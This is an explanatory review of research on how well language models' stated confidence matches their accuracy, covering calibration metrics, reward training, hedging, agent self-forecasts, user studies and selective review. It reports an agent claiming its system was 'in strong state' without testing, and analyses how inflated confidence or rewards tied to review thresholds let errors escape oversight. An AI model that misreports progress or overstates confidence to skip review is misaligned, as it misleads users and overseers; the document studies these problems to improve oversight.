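People without access to a model's internals can measure its confidence by asking it for a number from 0 to 100, or by converting a likelihood word in its answer into a number. They can also ask the same question ten times and see how often the answers match. If eight of the answers are "Lima", the model's consistency is 80%, though this method takes ten times as much computation as a single answer. The methods can give different results, since a model may state 95% every time while giving five different answers. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers published since 2022 on how models express uncertainty and found that most used only numbers.

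### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration in this research is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% on 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%), and it states 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is

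0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09.

The ECE resembles the reliability term of the Brier score, but it uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and it doesn't measure resolution. The model got 69 of the 100 questions right, so it could have had a perfect ECE of zero by stating 69% every time. The ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and opposite errors can cancel. If a model states 80% on 50 history questions and gets them all right, and states 80% on 50 chemistry questions and gets 30 right, its ECE is zero, even though it is underconfident in history and overconfident in chemistry.

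Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The model in the first example scores only 0.58. The AUROC ignores the level of confidence, so a model that stated 3% on every right answer and 2% on every wrong one would score 1.

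### From GPT-3 to current models

Damani and colleagues summarize the early work. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, using how often it was right as the target. In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence numbers stated by models trained on human feedback were better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities.

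Results for newer models vary widely. On the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Two models beat the human tester. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models on labelling texts for social scientists. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.066 and 0.075 for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, and above 0.157 for the other 16.

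The table draws on three more studies from the autumn of 2026. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), AI agents answered questions based on evidence. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models used satellite images to answer questions about changes in land use.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
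| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering from evidence (answers stated at 90% or more) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Satellite questions computed from records | GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 94.5% |
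| Satellite questions computed from records | Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91.8% |
| Satellite questions that need a map | GPT-6.1 Sol | 84% | 88.6% |
| Satellite questions that need a map | Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 66.1% |

A model can be well calibrated on one task and not on another. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly overconfident about authors and slightly underconfident about satellite images. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly calibrated on one kind of satellite question and 25 points too confident on the other.

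A badly calibrated number can still be useful to someone who knows the model's record. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for an author, it was right 87% of the time. A user who took the 25% literally would have rejected many correct answers. On the satellite questions, GPT-6 Astra was right 98.9% of the time when it stated at least 90%, and 82% of the time when it stated less than 70%.

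On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is nearly useless even to someone who knows the model's track record. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge a writer's age. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. DeepSeek V4 stated about 88% almost every time. Stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

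Most of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers, which are easy to score. But people often consult a model because they don't know the answer, and questions nobody has answered may be harder in ways these tests don't measure.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of the overconfidence to how developers grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores 60 + 40 × 0.2 = 68 on average, with 32 errors. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however small the chance of being right, so developers who select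 or train models for high scores will tend to get models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

The 2025 paper proposes penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which seems to be a slip.) The model that guesses now has an expected score of 68 − 32 × 3 = −28 points, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

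In a later Nature article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions with stated penalties for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

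In the same article, the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. Their scores imply that, on questions that mentioned no penalty, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the total and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer might still reject this useful fix, because it would make the model look worse on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

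This argument explains guessing better than it explains false confidence, since a model could guess and add that it was only 20% sure. But a test that doesn't score that estimate gives developers no reason to train the model to include it.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of output that earned a reward more likely. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated confidence also counts:

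1. The model reasons about the question and gives an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, then states a confidence q between 0 and 1.
3. A program checks the answer, scoring it c = 1 if right and c = 0 if wrong.
4. The reward is c − (q − c)², which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty.

The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A right answer stated at 80% gets 0.96, a wrong one at 80% gets −0.64, and a wrong one at 10% gets −0.01. Because the Brier score is proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

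The second property isn't automatic. If the reward contained only the Brier penalty, a model could earn a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty would have the same problem, even with the extra point for a right answer. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would get zero.

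The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
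| Reward including the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row shows the scores a model would get by always claiming to be certain. It was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, it halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still large.

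The new method also lengthened answers from 92 to 249 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). Leaving out the written analysis reduced this to 113 tokens and still gave an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A simpler change is to reward "I don't know" directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

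### Fitting the hedge to the model's consistency

Training with a scoring rule requires questions with known answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, avoid this by matching the model's words to its own consistency:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
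3. Look up the likelihood word for that share in a table based on the averages that Vogel and colleagues collected from studies of people. "Possible" covers 40–55%, "likely" 55–70%, "quite likely" 70–80%, "very likely" 80–90% and "certain" anything higher.
4. Have another model work the word into the answer.
5. Train the original model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to choose such words without repeated sampling.

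If six of the other nine answers agree, for example, the share is 67% and the answer becomes "likely". The researchers scored faithfulness by comparing how sure an answer sounds with how consistent the model's answers are, where 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. Across three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, training raised the score from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Asking a model to express its uncertainty without this training raised the score only to between 0.55 and 0.59. For the largest model, the improvement from training also held on two other sets of questions.

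Preparing the training data took 15 hours, and training a model took about two and a half hours on one high-end processor. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Some of the new answers are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model named Bryan Elsley and called this "unlikely". That word may reflect how consistently the model gives that answer, but most people asking for a name would rather hear "I don't know".

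A more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong name ten times out of ten, this method trains it to call the answer "certain".

### What models learn when they train to predict their accuracy

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) shows that this weakness can appear even when the training target is accuracy. The researchers trained ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Part of this gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the researchers asked the models for a number before training and used a probe afterwards.

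The study then compared the trained confidence with accuracy, measured as the probability the model gave to the right option, and with consistency, measured as how concentrated its probabilities were on any single option. On arithmetic questions close to the training data, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics it hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Across models and datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

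Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on option B and 1% on each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88 on Yax and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy is 97% if B is right and 1% if C is right, but its consistency is the same in both cases. A model that learned a common misconception from its training text can assign it as much probability as a fact. On an unfamiliar subject, the model has no internal sign that distinguishes the misconception from a fact. This is why confidence was far too high on many questions where a model reliably chose the same wrong option.

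Asking a model the same question again doesn't reveal an error it makes consistently, because the answer will be the same. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise notes that methods based on agreement can miss consistent errors. Finding them requires information from outside the model, such as a source to check or a record of the model's accuracy on that subject.

Yax and colleagues studied small models that answered without writing out any reasoning. Larger models that reason at length might correct some of these errors, for instance when a familiar answer contradicts something else in their reasoning.

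### Agents forecasting their own success

An AI agent that takes dozens of steps to fix a program can forecast its success before it starts, while it works or after it finishes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected all three kinds of forecast for 100 difficult programming tasks. The forecasts came from a separate copy of the agent's model, which could read the code but not run it.

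| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after seeing the finished work | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after the attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work didn't make the forecasts better at separating successes from failures. It may have made them worse, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, the forecast chance of success before the attempt was 45%, because of a specific technical risk. It rose to 82% after the reviewer saw a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

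Forecasts made during the work weren't much more useful. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which is below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so an overseer who stopped the work when confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that went on to succeed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a forecast reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. GPT's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount on good and bad solutions, so the instruction lowered its confidence without making it better at telling them apart. Rescaling GPT's original forecasts with a standard statistical formula reduced the ECE to 0.01 without the search for bugs. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts,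 so the AUROC was still only 0.58, which shows that forecasts can have an excellent ECE and still be poor at separating good solutions from bad ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half. The models' choices mostly made sense given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. In a separate test on longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

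Later studies also found overconfidence in other settings. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success before attempting command-line tasks. The forecasts exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On harder tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the forecasts fell less than the success rates. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that required acting in an environment. The models began by predicting almost complete success and lowered their forecasts as they worked. Their judgments after the tasks were more accurate but also more confident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was still between 0.09 and 0.35.

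An agent's confidence may appear to predict success only because it reflects how long the attempt has lasted. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two untrained agents on simulated household tasks. Their confidence at each step predicted success with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70. But a formula that used only the number of steps taken, and rated early steps above late ones, scored 0.82 and 0.76, because failed attempts tend to run longer. Pooling forecasts from all stages of a task can therefore make an agent seem to have self-knowledge even when a step count would predict success just as well.

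On tasks that last many hours, agents can also make optimistic predictions without checking them. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent trying to improve a machine-learning method reported that its system was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was supposed to beat. The agent had just changed the code or launched a job, and hadn't run a test.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on unsolved problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit and asked the model to resolve the other 87. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71, higher than that of any coding agent in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

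A mathematician with time to check only a few of the attempted proofs could therefore sensibly start with those given the highest forecasts. The percentages themselves are less reliable, because a conjecture was more likely to get onto the list if the model had overestimated its chances.

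## Studies of users and overseers acting on an AI system's confidence

Most people who consult an AI system have no record of its past accuracy, so they must judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. In the study, 301 people in the US read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Each participant rated 40 answers, estimating the chance that each was right.

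The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. It ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6. They also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of that overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. The models got only 50 to 63% right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high.

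In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, but also with length. They trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than its short ones (34 words). The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

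Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its internal confidence. They kept only the estimates people had made when the two happened to match, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied low internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The effect might be larger in practice, because participants never used a system with consistently informative hedges and so could not learn to rely on them.

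Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but not the accuracy of the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one, and these participants had little knowledge of their own to use.

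### What "85% confident" means to users

A chatbot can also display its confidence beside its answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight young Americans about such displays. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

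These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that a drug dose is wrong has good reason to look it up, but someone who thinks the chatbot has already looked it up does not.

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or reviewed the sources.

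Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. In the wrong answer about the drug, the starting dose was five times too high. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer. Others showed only source icons, or neither icons nor confidence.

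On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to correctness, but this difference was about as large as the one between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62). People trusted labels such as "high confidence" slightly more than percentages.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust depended overwhelmingly on correctness, and the type of display no longer affected it. This isn't very surprising, since a confidence figure adds nothing about an answer once you know it is wrong. The figure should still affect how far you believe the system's next one, because 30% was a much better forecast for a wrong answer than 85%, but one answer is little evidence.

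Trust fell more on average after high-confidence answers (by 0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Ulmer and colleagues describe similar findings about human speakers, who persuade people by sounding confident but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. In the chatbot experiment, though, high confidence had raised people's first impressions, so their trust had further to fall.

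### Hedges, scores and decisions

Nobody in that experiment had to act on the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. A display can change either one without improving the other.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The true difference between the two wordings could still be small, so these results don't establish that the first-person wording is better.

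Kim and colleagues randomly chose which answers contained a hedge, so the hedges couldn't show participants which answers were wrong. People probably did better because the hedges made them check other sources. If so, the benefit depends on having other sources to check, which would explain why better-matched wording didn't improve people's answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

A numerical display can instead discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow the model's links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and one saw uncertain words shaded red.

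People who saw the diagram clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no display of uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. One participant said that the tool had already summarised the key information. Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. But with only 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points.

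*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines whether people accept an AI system's work. In the task, a person describes puzzle pieces to an AI system, which chooses and places them. The person normally can't see the result. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such moves and asked whether they would accept each one or intervene, for example by undoing it or asking the AI to explain.

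| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

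The precise description helped even without a statement of confidence, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges helped a lot when the researchers put them only on wrong moves, but a real system can't do that because it doesn't know which moves are wrong. In this experiment, the model's own uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying the wrong moves.

Hedges based on that uncertainty made people more cautious about both right and wrong moves. The AI was right on only 36% of the moves, so in every 100 moves these hedges would lead people to reject about four more wrong moves and about seven more right ones than the description alone would. The hedges are worth using only if accepting a wrong move does at least one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

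None of these three experiments compared a word with a number for the same level of confidence. Experiments with human forecasts show that adding a number helps readers understand the intended probability, but they don't show whether it would help users of AI systems make better decisions.

### Choosing which work to review

An overseer who can't check everything can use selective review, in which a person checks the system's work only when its stated confidence is below a threshold. The cost-loss rule gives a starting point for setting that threshold. If a review costs $5 and an undetected error costs $50, a review is worth paying for when the chance of error is above 10%, which means a confidence below 90%. If there aren't enough reviewers to check all the work below 90%, the threshold has to be lower.

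Suppose two systems each do the same 1,000 tasks, and the reviewers have time to check 200. Each system makes 170 errors, spread over the tasks in the same way, but one is calibrated and the other is overconfident.

| Tasks | Number | Errors | Calibrated system states | Overconfident system states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 600 | 30 | 95% | 99% |
| Medium | 200 | 40 | 80% | 95% |
| Hard | 200 | 100 | 50% | 85% |

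If reviewers check every task with a stated confidence below 70%, they receive the calibrated system's 200 hard tasks. If they find and fix every error in those tasks, they remove 100 of the 170 errors. The overconfident system's stated confidence never falls below 85%, so reviewers see none of its work and all 170 errors remain. Reviewing 200 of its tasks at random would have removed about 34.

The overseer can solve this problem by reviewing the 200 tasks with the lowest stated confidence instead of using a threshold. The overconfident system still ranks the tasks correctly, so the reviewers get the same hard tasks and remove the same 100 errors. But its stated confidence implies that the other 800 tasks contain 600 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.05 = 16 errors, when they contain 70. An overseer who expects only 16 errors may see no need for more reviewers.

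Ranking tasks by confidence alone also leaves out how much damage an error would do. A 5% chance of a $10,000 error costs $500 on average, while a 50% chance of a $100 error costs $50. The reviewer should therefore check the first task before the second, even though the system is much more confident about the first.

Many systems can't rank their work nearly as well as the two in this example. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if puzzle-playing models flagged every move on which their uncertainty was above the median, they would catch 57 to 68% of the wrong moves but also flag 41 to 48% of the right ones. At the best of these rates, a system would flag about 456 of the 1,000 tasks, including 116 errors. Reviewers with time to check 200 of those would find about 51 errors. That is more than the 34 they would find by checking tasks at random, but only about half as many as they would find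 with the calibrated system.

This is a calculation from test results, not a trial of selective review. There seem to be few if any studies of organisations that use such a scheme with language models, so there is little evidence on how carefully reviewers work after weeks of flagged tasks, or on whether other staff stop questioning work that skips review.

The assumption that reviewers find every error is also optimistic. In the puzzle experiment, people who saw only the AI's original message accepted 78% of wrong moves. If reviewers missed errors at that rate, they would remove only 22 of the 100 errors in the hard tasks. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people followed an AI's advice more often when its confidence was high but didn't make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Reviewers therefore need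 something the system lacked, such as expertise, a reliable source or a test they can run.

### Forecasting rain and forecasting one's own work

An AI system's stated confidence can determine whether anyone checks its work, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. In the example, the overseer learns how the 200 reviewed tasks turned out but not the other 800, so the record omits the answers the system was most confident in.

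The overseer could fill this gap by using 50 of the 200 reviews on a random sample of the high-confidence tasks. This sample would contain more than four errors on average, while the overconfident system's figures imply about one. However, reviewers would see 50 fewer hard tasks and remove about 79 errors instead of 100.

Using stated confidence to decide what to accept can also undermine a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which rewards honesty only if the stated number doesn't affect the system's reward in any other way. Suppose developers train a system with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence and a bonus whenever that confidence meets the 70% threshold. On a task where the system has a 50% chance of being right, stating 70% instead of 50% adds (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 to the expected penalty. If the bonus is larger than 0.04, the system gets a higher expected reward by overstating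 its confidence.

Training on people's reactions can have a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may give overconfident explanations because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a confident tone increased trust even in wrong answers. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, high confidence improved the ratings of both right and wrong answers before participants knew which were which, so training on those ratings would reward confidence. Ratings given after people learned the outcome would mostly reward correctness, but chatbot users may never learn whether an answer was right.

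Public reactions can also distort human forecasts, as when The Weather Channel avoided saying 50%. With an AI model, though, training can build the distortion into every answer.

Steyvers and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve human preferences. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may continue with text that fits that answer, much as people defend a choice they have already made. The finding in the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) is consistent with this. If so, an overseer who asks for a confidence figure after the answer may mainly learn how firmly the model has settled on that answer.

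A model can also repeat one mistake many times. If it answers 100 different questions with a well-calibrated confidence of 90%, it will usually make between 4 and 16 errors. If 100 users ask the same question and the model always gives the same answer, there will be either no errors or 100. The average is ten errors in both cases, but the repeated question is far more dangerous, and it adds only one independent result to the model's track record. A second copy of the model might well approve the same mistake, but a human reviewer who finds it once can look for it elsewhere.

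Stated confidence may give no warning of such mistakes. When Poelitz and colleagues added look-alike pieces to the puzzle, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. The models usually stated about as much confidence in the wrong piece as they had in the right one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so an overseer may not be able to spot such a mistake by reading the model's reasoning either.

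### The procedure behind a percentage

A precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) argues that people expect an expert's probability to come from a well-understood procedure, because the ones they usually see are rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls. If your financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, you would be angry to learn that the figure was a guess, even a sincere one.

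Valentine was writing about AI researchers who estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone, but the objection also applies to a chatbot's claim to be "85% confident". The interviewee who thought that a confident chatbot had double-checked its answer made the same inference.

Vaguer words would avoid suggesting that a procedure produced the estimate, but they would bring back the problem Kent found in 1951. One of Valentine's alternatives, "a small but serious chance", is close to "a serious possibility". Valentine accepts that such wording loses the actual estimate. Another option is to give the number and add that no good models support it, though people who quote the number may leave out the explanation.

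A better reply, where possible, is to publish the model's track record. Suppose a developer can show that 1,690 of the last 2,000 medical answers a model gave with 85% confidence were right. That is 84.5%, and chance alone would typically move the figure by less than one point. Users would then have good grounds for believing the model's next 85% estimate on a medical question, even if nobody could explain how the model arrived at it. They might also pay attention to the record. Poelitz and colleagues describe a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of AI advice more than the AI's stated confidence did.

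The record should come from the same version of the model that will be used, with similar questions and the same way of asking for confidence, and it should include answers that nobody would normally review. AI developers can build such a record faster than intelligence agencies can, because they can run a model on thousands of questions with known answers instead of waiting years to see what happens.

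Valentine's own example, human extinction, cannot be checked against a track record, because it would happen at most once and leave nobody to score the forecast. A researcher who gives it a 20% chance can only explain the reasons for the number.
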